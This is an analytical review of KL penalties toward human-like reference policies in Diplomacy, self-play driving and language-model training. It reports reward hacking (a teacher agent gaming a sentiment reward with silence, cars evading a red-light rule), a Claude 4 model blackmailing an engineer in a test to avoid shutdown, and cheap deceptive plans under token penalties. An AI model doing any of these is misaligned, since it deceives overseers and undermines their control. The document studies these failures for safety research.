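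Sometimes designers can avoid such a harm by choosing a different equilibrium. Suppose bluffing in Kuhn poker caused harm outside the game. A uniform reference leads the first player to bluff with 18% of its jacks, but an equilibrium in which it never bluffs is just as safe against a perfect opponent. Self-play doesn't favor that equilibrium, so designers have to know that bluffing is harmful and build the reference to discourage it.

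The second player has no such choice. In every equilibrium, it bluffs a third of the time when it holds a jack and the first player checks. If it never bluffed, a KL penalty towards any of these equilibria would be about 0.41 nats each time this situation arose.

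## What changes when self-play is tied to human behaviour?

A KL penalty towards a human-like policy makes self-play agents better at dealing with people, or at least with programs and recordings that stand in for people. The best evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy and from simulated driving, where an agent has to share conventions with others while pursuing its own goal. In both, the agent gets much of its skill from the reward, and the human reference helps determine which of several workable styles it adopts.

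### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order matches that attack exactly, so allies have to expect the same move. In the no-press version, players can't talk and can signal only through their moves. Seven equally good players would each average a score of 1/7, or about 14.3%.

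*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human data. On each turn, one network proposes actions for every player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. A search procedure approximates an equilibrium among the proposed actions, and both networks learn from the result. In a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck.

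The results were different in the seven-player game. The table shows how one agent scored against six copies of another. DipNet is a network that imitates human moves, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to such networks.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
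| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone human-like agent gets almost nothing among six DORAs. A lone DORA does better among human-like agents, but still gets less than an equal share against SearchBot. It beats DipNet, a weak player, but SearchBot scores 49.4% against the same opponents. DORA also fails among copies from a second training run, so its trouble isn't limited to human-like opponents; each run seems to produce its own conventions.

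Starting from human play helps, but the advantage shrinks with further self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent called DNVI, which began with networks trained on human games. In a variant called DNVI-NPU, the original human-trained network kept proposing the moves during self-play. Against six human-like SearchBots, DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. DNVI scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000, a fall within the margin of error.

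### Holding self-play to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces piKL, a method that adds a KL penalty to the search itself. The reference policy, τ, is a network trained to imitate human play, and the search applies the usual KL penalty to every player for departing from it. If the search converges, each player's policy has the same form as the single-agent optimum, except that an action's reward is its average score against the other players.

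At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the cloned network and scored 1.4 times as much. A milder penalty, β = 0.001, made the agent both stronger and more human-like than unpenalised search, improving its score by about 5% and its accuracy by about 6%. DORA's most probable order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time, and DNVI-NPU's matched it 37.8% of the time.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then used penalised search throughout self-play training and kept the human reference fixed. The search draws each player's penalty coefficient, β, at random, so the agent learns to deal with players who stay close to human play and with players who mostly try to maximise their score. One version of the agent, Diplodocus-High, trained with β values of 0.01 and 0.1,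 and the other, Diplodocus-Low, with 0.0001 and 0.1.

The team tested the agents in a mixed population of programs and then entered four of them in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The ranks below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games and adjust for the strength of the opposition and the starting position.

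| Agent | Score in mixed population | Score against people | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| DNVI-NPU | 20% | not entered | |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | 15% | not entered | |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

DNVI started from human play but finished only two points above DORA, which had never seen any. The penalty preserved human behaviour that was lost when self-play only started from it. DNVI also used a different search procedure in these games, which could explain part of the gap, so Bakhtin and colleagues also compared the agents using the same search at test time. DNVI and DORA still drifted away from human moves during training, and they scored far below Diplodocus-High against six human-like opponents. This agrees with Leal's small poker games, where the final bluffing rate depended on the reference policy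 rather than the starting policy.

The penalty on Diplodocus's own moves was very weak during play. After the first turn, it chose its actions with β = 0.0001. At the exact optimum, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score then multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000. The agent's divergence from the reference can be at most the largest possible reward divided by β. With scores up to 1, that limit is 10,000 nats per turn, which is too loose to rule out any policy of interest. The human reference must have helped mainly through training and through the agent's predictions of the other players.

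BRBot's results support the same conclusion. It had no penalty on its own play, but it trained against six players that stayed very close to the cloned human policy. It came sixth in the tournament, but its score of 23% is within the margin of error of both Diplodocus agents' scores. Human data can therefore make an agent compatible with people by shaping its partners, without limiting what the agent itself does. However, Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot in the mixed population. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot overfitted to the cloned policy, which blunders more than real players do.

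The tournament scores are uncertain by about four percentage points for each of the top agents, so first place doesn't show that Diplodocus-High is better than the best people. Its lead over DORA is much harder to explain by chance. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

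### Thirty minutes of human driving

Many tasks lack the large archives of human games that Diplomacy has. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human data a reference policy needs. Earlier work such as *SPACeR* (2025) had tied self-play driving to a large model of human traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues instead cloned small reference policies from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by Waymo's expert human test drivers.

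They then trained new agents from random parameters for 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. In the main test, the agent controlled one car among recorded human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. A trip counted as safe if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

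| Human data in the reference | Safe trips | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, but off-road events more than doubled and the share of safe trips hardly changed. This is probably still an improvement, since a collision is more likely than leaving the road to hurt someone else.

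The at-fault collisions also became less severe. The largest change in speed at impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, and the share of collisions with a change above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the figures reported for the unpenalised agent are inconsistent. Its average change in speed is 2.1 metres per second, but the shares of its collisions above 1, 5 and 15 miles per hour imply an average of at least 2.5. The average and the shares may come from different sets of collisions.

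On its own, the 30-minute reference completed only 37% of trips safely, compared with 97% for the agent trained with a KL penalty towards it. So the agent learned to reach destinations safely from the reward rather than by copying the reference, while the penalty discouraged the more aggressive ways of doing so. The penalised agents kept longer distances, cut in less and gave way at junctions.

They also drove much more slowly, taking 64 steps on average to finish an episode instead of 38. The training method discounts future reward by 1% per step, so the faster arrival adds about 0.16 to the discounted value of a goal reward of 1, which is a stronger incentive to hurry than anyone wanted. The human reference corrected this error in the reward without anyone having to identify it. A simpler change, such as a weaker discount or a speed limit, might have prevented some of the same collisions,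 but the study did not test one.

### How little human data is enough?

The 10-minute reference reduced at-fault collisions but led to more collisions in total than having no reference. Since the penalty had the same weight in every penalised run, the difference between the 10-minute and 30-minute results must come from the quality of the reference. Using more than 30 minutes of data brought small gains. A standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human traffic rose from 0.68 without a reference to about 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and didn't improve with more.

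Besides the 30 minutes of human driving, the agents had human information from the scenes they trained in, up to 50,000 of them from Waymo's recordings, which supplied the roads, the starting positions and each driver's eventual destination. At nine seconds each, 50,000 scenes are about 125 hours of recorded traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only 10 scenes, an agent with the 30-minute reference caused collisions in 14% of tests, 20 times the rate with 50,000. Maps and destinations are easier to collect than examples of good driving, but having a small set of driving examples doesn't remove the need for many scenes.

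Imitation alone led to more collisions, even with far more data. SMART, a leading imitation model, caused collisions in 12.5% of tests when trained on 30 minutes of driving, and in 1.6% when trained on the full Waymo dataset, which is about 52 days of driving. The lower rate is still more than double that of the self-play agent with the 30-minute reference.

Recorded traffic is an imperfect test of coordination, because the other cars can't react. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute reference cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. When the other cars followed simple rules and could brake for the agent, collisions fell less, from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the share of safe trips stayed at 89%. Nobody has tested these agents on real roads.

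Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents among recorded drivers instead of copies of themselves. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with recorded traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests with their own copies. As with BRBot, training with human-like partners gave the agents much of the compatibility that a reference policy can provide, though this compatibility carried over less well to other partners.

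### The divergence the other way round

The driving study measures the divergence as KL(τ‖π), while the usual penalty is KL(π‖τ). This makes a large difference to what the penalty secures. For an action x that the reference sometimes takes, the optimum is now

π(x) = β · τ(x) / ( μ − r(x) ),

where μ is a constant, no smaller than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. As GX-Chen and colleagues found, the highest-scoring action can receive probability even if the reference never takes it.

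In the original three-action example, with β = 0.25, the probability of C, the possible exploit, is 26% under the usual penalty and 73% under the reversed one. If C's 1% in the reference policy is moved to A, so that the reference never takes C, the probability of C falls to zero under the usual penalty but stays at 73% under the reversed one.

The reversed penalty guarantees a minimum probability for every action the reference takes. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no action can fall below β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, which is one fifth when β = 0.25. A driver under this penalty keeps some tendency to wait wherever people often wait. But the penalty does little to stop the driver from doing something that people never do, if the reward for it is high enough. The usual penalty prevents actions that people never take, but does little to preserve the ones they often take.

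Jacob and colleagues used one direction of the KL penalty for chess and Go and the other for Diplomacy, and didn't find the choice critical. But they were measuring playing strength and the prediction of ordinary human moves. The choice matters most for rare, harmful actions that score well, which neither their experiments nor the driving study tested for.

The driving penalty also applies in the situations the agent reaches, which may be unlike anything in 30 minutes of expert driving. When the car is about to leave the road, for example, the reference policy has to extrapolate what a person would do. This may be one reason off-road events became more common.

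### Naturalistic driving without a human reference

Self-play without human data can also produce driving that fits in with people. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without any recorded driving. One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. It beat the best previous results on three driving benchmarks, including two built from recordings of real traffic. In 44,097 scenes from Waymo's data, it had 187 collisions, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault.

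Agents are rewarded for reaching their goals and for staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. They are penalised for collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms and regard the approach as laborious. The simulator also gives each agent random weights on these terms, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. No agent can see another's weights, so each has to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

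GIGAFLOW's agents received human conventions through the reward and the maps. A lane-alignment term in the reward trains the agent to drive on the conventional side of the road, so random self-play partners can't settle on the other side. Designers who can list the conventions that matter can do without a human reference. GIGAFLOW's best-known safety figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, is weaker evidence about driving among people, because every other driver in that test was a copy of the same agent.

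Hand-written conventions can have gaps. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents by a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward penalised crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some agents swerved into the oncoming lane, went round the line and drove through the red light. This reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others came from a mismatch between the training rule and the benchmark's rule.

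The reward also had no term for stop signs, and the agents stopped at them only when another vehicle was coming. Of the stop-sign violations, 14% created a dangerous situation. On CARLA, one of the benchmarks GIGAFLOW had led, Sisask and colleagues' two models scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against GIGAFLOW's 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had trained on different maps, so the reward explains only part of the gap. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights, even though Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled them in much the same way as they did.

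A human reference can supply such habits without anyone listing them, but only if it has the information they depend on. The agents in Cornelisse and colleagues' study observe roads and other road users but not traffic lights. Their reference could learn to slow down behind a queue, but not to stop in response to a red light.

Some recent work still uses no human reference. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, with separate rewards and physics for each, and uses neither recorded trajectories nor a reference policy trained by imitation.

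### The missing comparison

These studies mostly compare a human reference with no reference, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reference being human-like and how much from having a fixed reference at all. Any fixed reference might help by slowing the agent's drift or keeping its behaviour varied. To separate the two effects, researchers could train the same agent twice with equally strong penalties, once towards a cloned human policy and once towards a frozen self-play policy, and test both with people. No published study seems to have done this.

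The nearest precedent is 2019 work by Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, which Jacob and colleagues describe. It penalises an agent for departing from an equilibrium strategy calculated in advance, to balance safety against the chance to exploit a weak opponent. The reference strategy isn't human, but the aim is to avoid losing to opponents, not to cooperate with people.

In Diplomacy, two DORA runs scored only 3.2% and 7.5% against each other, so a strong penalty towards one frozen DORA would probably tie the new agent to conventions that even another DORA doesn't share. The effect of a self-play reference is harder to predict in driving. The unpenalised agents already made 96.7% of their trips among recorded human traffic safely, so a frozen copy of one would be a far more competent reference than the 30-minute human clone. But it would also preserve the agents' tendency to hurry, which the human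 reference helped to correct.

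## Is a human-like reference policy enough?

In Diplomacy and driving, the penalty kept agents close to networks that imitate people, not to the people themselves. These networks can differ from the people they copy, especially in situations their training data never covered, and an agent that is good at earning reward will tend to exploit the difference. Even a perfect imitation would copy whatever harm people do.

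### Close to the imitator, far from the person

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a kilometre of a third are within two kilometres of each other. In the earlier example, the operator never pressed the button. An agent could match an imitator that pressed it one time in a thousand, and the agent's KL divergence from the operator would still be infinite.

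A KL penalty toward an imitator of a person can still let the agent do things the person never does. Training the imitator reduces KL(person‖imitator), which rises very little if the imitator gives such an action a small probability. The agent's penalty is KL(agent‖imitator), which allows the agent to take that action often if the reward is large enough. For example, suppose the person never presses a button, but the imitator presses it 0.1% of the time. If pressing it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the optimal policy with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 presses it 96% of the time.

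More data helps in familiar situations. An imitator that has observed the operator N times without seeing a button press might use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of a press at 1/(N + 2). After a million observations, the optimal policy would press the button only about 2% of the time. But in a situation that has never occurred before, N is zero and the estimate is 1/2.

### The price of switching in a new situation

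Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal imitator. It uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that treats every possible program as a hypothesis about how the demonstrator chooses actions. A program n bits long starts with weight 2^−n, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The imitator updates the weights on the demonstrator's recorded actions and predicts with the weighted average. The proof has four steps:

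1. Take any program in the mixture and add some code. The new program predicts the same actions as the old one until an event E happens. After that, it searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible utility and predicts that the demonstrator will follow it.
2. The added code is Δ bits long. It has to describe E, the utility function and the level of utility to aim for, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. The new program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the old one's weight.
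3. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the demonstrator can change their relative weights.
4. When E happens for the first time, programs of the new kind hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimising policy gives it.

It follows that the optimising policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ · log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit, over the rest of the agent's life. (The paper states a slightly looser bound.) Switching to the optimising policy adds divergence once, and acting on it afterwards adds no more. The bound doesn't depend on the demonstrator's conduct, so it holds even if the demonstrator would never behave like the optimising policy.

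How much this matters depends on Δ. If the added code takes 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, while a lifetime budget of 20 nats covers only 29 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every budget fails. It is most worrying for long-running agents, since an allowance of 0.01 nats per action adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 actions. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the 1,000-bit switch is at most 69 units of reward, which an agent that gains an extra 0.01 per step recovers in about 7,000 steps. If the agent's lifetime reward lies between 0 and 1, a penalty that large would exceed anything the agent could gain by switching.

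An agent with no urgent task can also imitate the reference policy, using none of its KL budget, until something unprecedented happens, and then switch to a different policy.

None of this requires a heavy-tailed reward error, because the theorem's utility lies between 0 and 1. The argument does assume that near-maximal utility is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, because the surest way for a capable agent to keep its reward high may be to take control of the process that sets it.

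The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest such description grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the step number as the event, since each step number is new when it arrives. The proof counts events arbitrarily far in the future, which an agent may never reach, but nearby events have short descriptions too. Describing a step number below a trillion takes about 40 bits plus a little overhead, which adds roughly 28 nats to the bound. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

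Switching from KL divergence to total variation distance, another standard measure, can make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Moving 1% of the probability to an action adds the same amount to this distance whether the reference takes that action often or never. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a cap on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected utility, even if the reference is the trusted person.

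### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without fine-tuning, played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

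The researchers first tried the usual per-token penalty but couldn't find a good coefficient. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. So they built a policy network that keeps to a KL budget for the whole conversation, and set the budget at 10 or 20 nats, which is only about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

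With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many of these rewards fit into one conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it couldn't force complete silence, but it used most of its budget to make silence more likely. In both cases, most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once the conversation contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself assigned a higher probability to more of them.

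Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare transcripts, and it rated the untrained base model better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%, with margins of about four points. By that judge's standard, the agent was reward hacking, since it did worse than its own reference policy. Doubling the conversation's length without raising the budget did not make the teacher more normal. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

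A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student saying things like "I didn't want to bother you." If this reasonable guess is right, the agent was much further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them.

The experiment leaves part of the argument untested. The theory assumes that near-optimal policies are simple *because* a short program can define them as optimal. Silence is simple for another reason and happened to score well with this sentiment model. Mixtral is also a weak model by 2026 standards, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the seven training runs because the agent had learned too little.

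The gap between theory and practice may be large. The ideal imitator gives weight to a brilliant plan because the code for "search for the best plan" is short, however long the plan itself is. A real language model can't run an unlimited search inside its predictions, so it might assign a low probability to every step of a skilled plan that no person has ever carried out. The agent would then incur a large KL penalty for following that plan. Dull, repetitive exploits like silence already incur only a small penalty. How far the penalty for skilled plans falls probably depends on how well future imitators can predict expert planning.

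### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic as a remedy. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, rather than the average. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

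Suppose three equally plausible models of an operator predict the following:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.883 | 0.80 |
| Call a supervisor | 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.03 | 0.110 | 0.03 |
| Press the button | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | | 0.17 |

If pressing the button earns 1 and the other actions earn 0, an agent with β = 0.1 presses it 99% of the time when its reference is the average, and never when its reference is the pessimistic one.

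The guarantee holds because the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, as long as the true model of the demonstrator is in the plausible set. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Under such a limit, the agent cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for including models is below δ times the true model's initial weight.

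That threshold can be extremely low. If describing the demonstrator takes 1,000 bits, the threshold has to be below 10^−301, and describing a person surely takes far more bits. The set then includes a vast number of models, which will often disagree, so the agent will often have to ask. Earlier work by Cohen and others shows that the chance of asking falls to zero over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite. A chance that falls as t^(−0.4) would satisfy this condition and still produce about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

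Nobody can yet run the method on a realistic problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. They also expect the method to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

Forum replies to Cohen and colleagues disagree about how serious that limit is. One argues that designers can judge results far beyond what they could achieve themselves, so they could reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would have thought of. Another replies that if an agent can infer from past rewards what would be rewarded in a new situation, it may equally be able to infer from past behaviour what would be normal there. The malaria example seems to favour the first view on judging results, since a cure is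 much easier to recognise than to find. But designers who recognise a cure could still miss harmful side effects of the steps that led to it, and preventing those is the reason for having a reference policy.

### Fluent text and changed plans

For language models, another concern is that the KL penalty may only keep the text fluent while the model's plans change freely, because developers usually apply the penalty token by token.

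A tight enough cap on the divergence between two policies' texts also caps the divergence between their plans, because a reader can infer a plan from the whole text, and the plans can't diverge more than the texts do. But the penalty can be much smaller for a deceptive plan than for a harmless change of style. Suppose the reference follows a deceptive plan in 1% of its 1,000-token replies. An agent that always follows that plan, and otherwise writes as the reference would, has a divergence of 4.6 nats. A harmless change of style that adds 0.05 nats per token has a divergence of 50 nats over the whole reply, so its penalty is about eleven times as large.

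Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning works through a few important tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models before and after training with verifiable rewards and finds substantial shifts in only a small fraction of next-token distributions. After swapping tokens between the two models, it concludes that those few positions contribute disproportionately to the gain in reasoning. Lambert likewise recalls from training the model Tülu 3 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was very good at changing behaviour selectively. Neither observation concerns deception, but both suggest that a low average divergence per token can accompany a large change in results.

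However, KL divergence tracks more than fluency. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) find that a fine-tuned model's divergence from its base model, measured on the new task, determines how much of its earlier knowledge and ability it loses. Models trained with reinforcement learning lose less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning tends towards solutions with low divergence. Staying close to the base model therefore helps preserve a model's abilities, but the model can keep them all and still use them for a different purpose.

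One forum reply suggests applying the penalty at several scales, both to tokens and to short summaries of the text. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student for the whole lesson" would look abnormal even where the individual tokens did not. The reply adds that a penalty towards the true human policy should have this effect automatically. If the reference policy is an imitator, summaries of its own conversations contain no information about people that its text lacks, so using them would only increase the penalty on changes of plan. But summaries of real human conversations could reveal mistakes in the imitator.

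### Harm in human behaviour

Even a perfectly human-like reference policy includes lying, fraud and cruelty, and a KL penalty can let a rare human fault become the usual behaviour. Suppose people deceive someone in 1% of the situations where it would benefit them, and successful deception gets 0.5 more reward than honesty. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy deceives in 60% of those situations.

Cohen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring the demonstrator to be trustworthy only about the particular outcomes the designers want to prevent. Carefully chosen people may never attempt to disable a safety system, even if they sometimes lie about being late. This works for a small group of known demonstrators, but not for a model trained on text from the whole internet, where somebody has described almost everything.

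It is also unclear whom an AI assistant's reference policy is imitating. Much of what people have written about AI is fiction in which the AI turns on its makers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this explains why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model acted on its own with software tools in a test, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI in such a story behaves. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

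### Changing what the model reads

If the reference policy's contents matter this much, developers could change the text it learns from. Several recent experiments did this and measured behaviour after further training. None varied a KL penalty, so they test how much a model's starting habits can be improved and how long the improvement lasts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. One model's data had most discussion of AI removed. Two others had about 1% synthetic documents added, which showed AIs facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The table shows how often each model chose the worse of two actions in written scenarios. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but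 not those in the second.

| Training text | Covered situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference remained after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which has an implicit KL penalty towards the model it starts from. When both models were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the unchanged one 34%. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. But the tests used multiple-choice questions and small models, and the later training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

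In this experiment, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the unchanged one after the same later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has learned to represent that behaviour. A developer who wants a safe reference policy therefore shouldn't assume that the cleanest data is best.

The benefit shrank in a larger test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used documents from the same dataset on a model similar to o4-mini, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The expected differences on the multiple-choice questions remained but were smaller. In realistic chats, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained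 on neither. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores were indistinguishable.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. In their best result, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. An earlier Anthropic study found that documents about reward hacking could make models do more or less of it, and that the change often lasted through later training. In its work on a method called Model Spec midtraining, Anthropic also found that documents of this kind improved the results of later alignment training, at every amount of that training it tested.

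The type of reinforcement learning may explain much of the disagreement. In Kutasov and colleagues' persistence test, the reward favoured harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers and gave no credit for good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training environments that encourage it.

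Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a fair set of rules called the Charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one model, with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the Charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%.

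In conversation, the two versions of the model were hard to tell apart, since both knew the Charter and endorsed it about equally often. In another experiment, on a smaller model, reading about the Charter before supervised fine-tuning raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points, but reading about it before reinforcement learning without written reasoning raised it by only 8. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

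The fall from 90% to 13% came from supervised examples, but the odds identity gives the size of reward error that would have the same effect. At the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, the reward for choosing the cheapest crew would have to be 0.41 higher than the reward for the Charter's choice. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.004 would be enough.

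## Does the penalty add any safety of its own?

The safety of a KL penalty depends on the reward as well as the reference policy. Designers write or learn a proxy reward with certain behaviour in mind, and it is usually more reliable for that behaviour than for any other. A penalty that keeps an agent near that behaviour therefore also keeps it where the proxy can be trusted. If this is right, a reference policy that is nothing like a person can still make optimisation much safer.

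### Where a proxy can be trusted

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this idea into a definition. They call a reward a proxy, relative to a given reference policy, if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the policy visits. They weight each state-action pair by the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted.

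One of their examples is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is for short journeys and the proxy is for high average speed. In ordinary traffic the two go together. But an agent that optimises average speed learns to stop a car on the on-ramp permanently. This keeps traffic on the motorway fast because nobody can merge, but the cars stuck on the ramp never finish their journeys.

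Nothing in the definition requires the reference policy to be human-like, but the same reward can be a good proxy under one reference and useless under another. In the three-action example, the proxy gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose it is right about A and B and wrong about C. The correlation with the true reward is then:

| True reward of C | Original reference (C 1% of the time) | Uniform reference |
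|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | 0.82 | 0 |
| −1 (harmful) | 0.35 | −0.65 |

Under the uniform reference, this reward doesn't count as a proxy at all.

A learned reward meets the definition almost automatically on the behaviour it was learned from. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if, on the reference policy's behaviour, a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then the correlation between the learned and true rewards is at least 1 − ε. An error of 10% of the variance therefore gives a correlation of at least 0.9. This holds for any reference policy, even a random one, but it does not cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

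### The bound, term by term

Let G be the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference. Let G̃ be the same quantity for the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy that goes only where the reference sometimes goes,

G ≥ (1/r) · ( G̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. It equals the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference's for each state and action, averaged under the new policy, minus 1.

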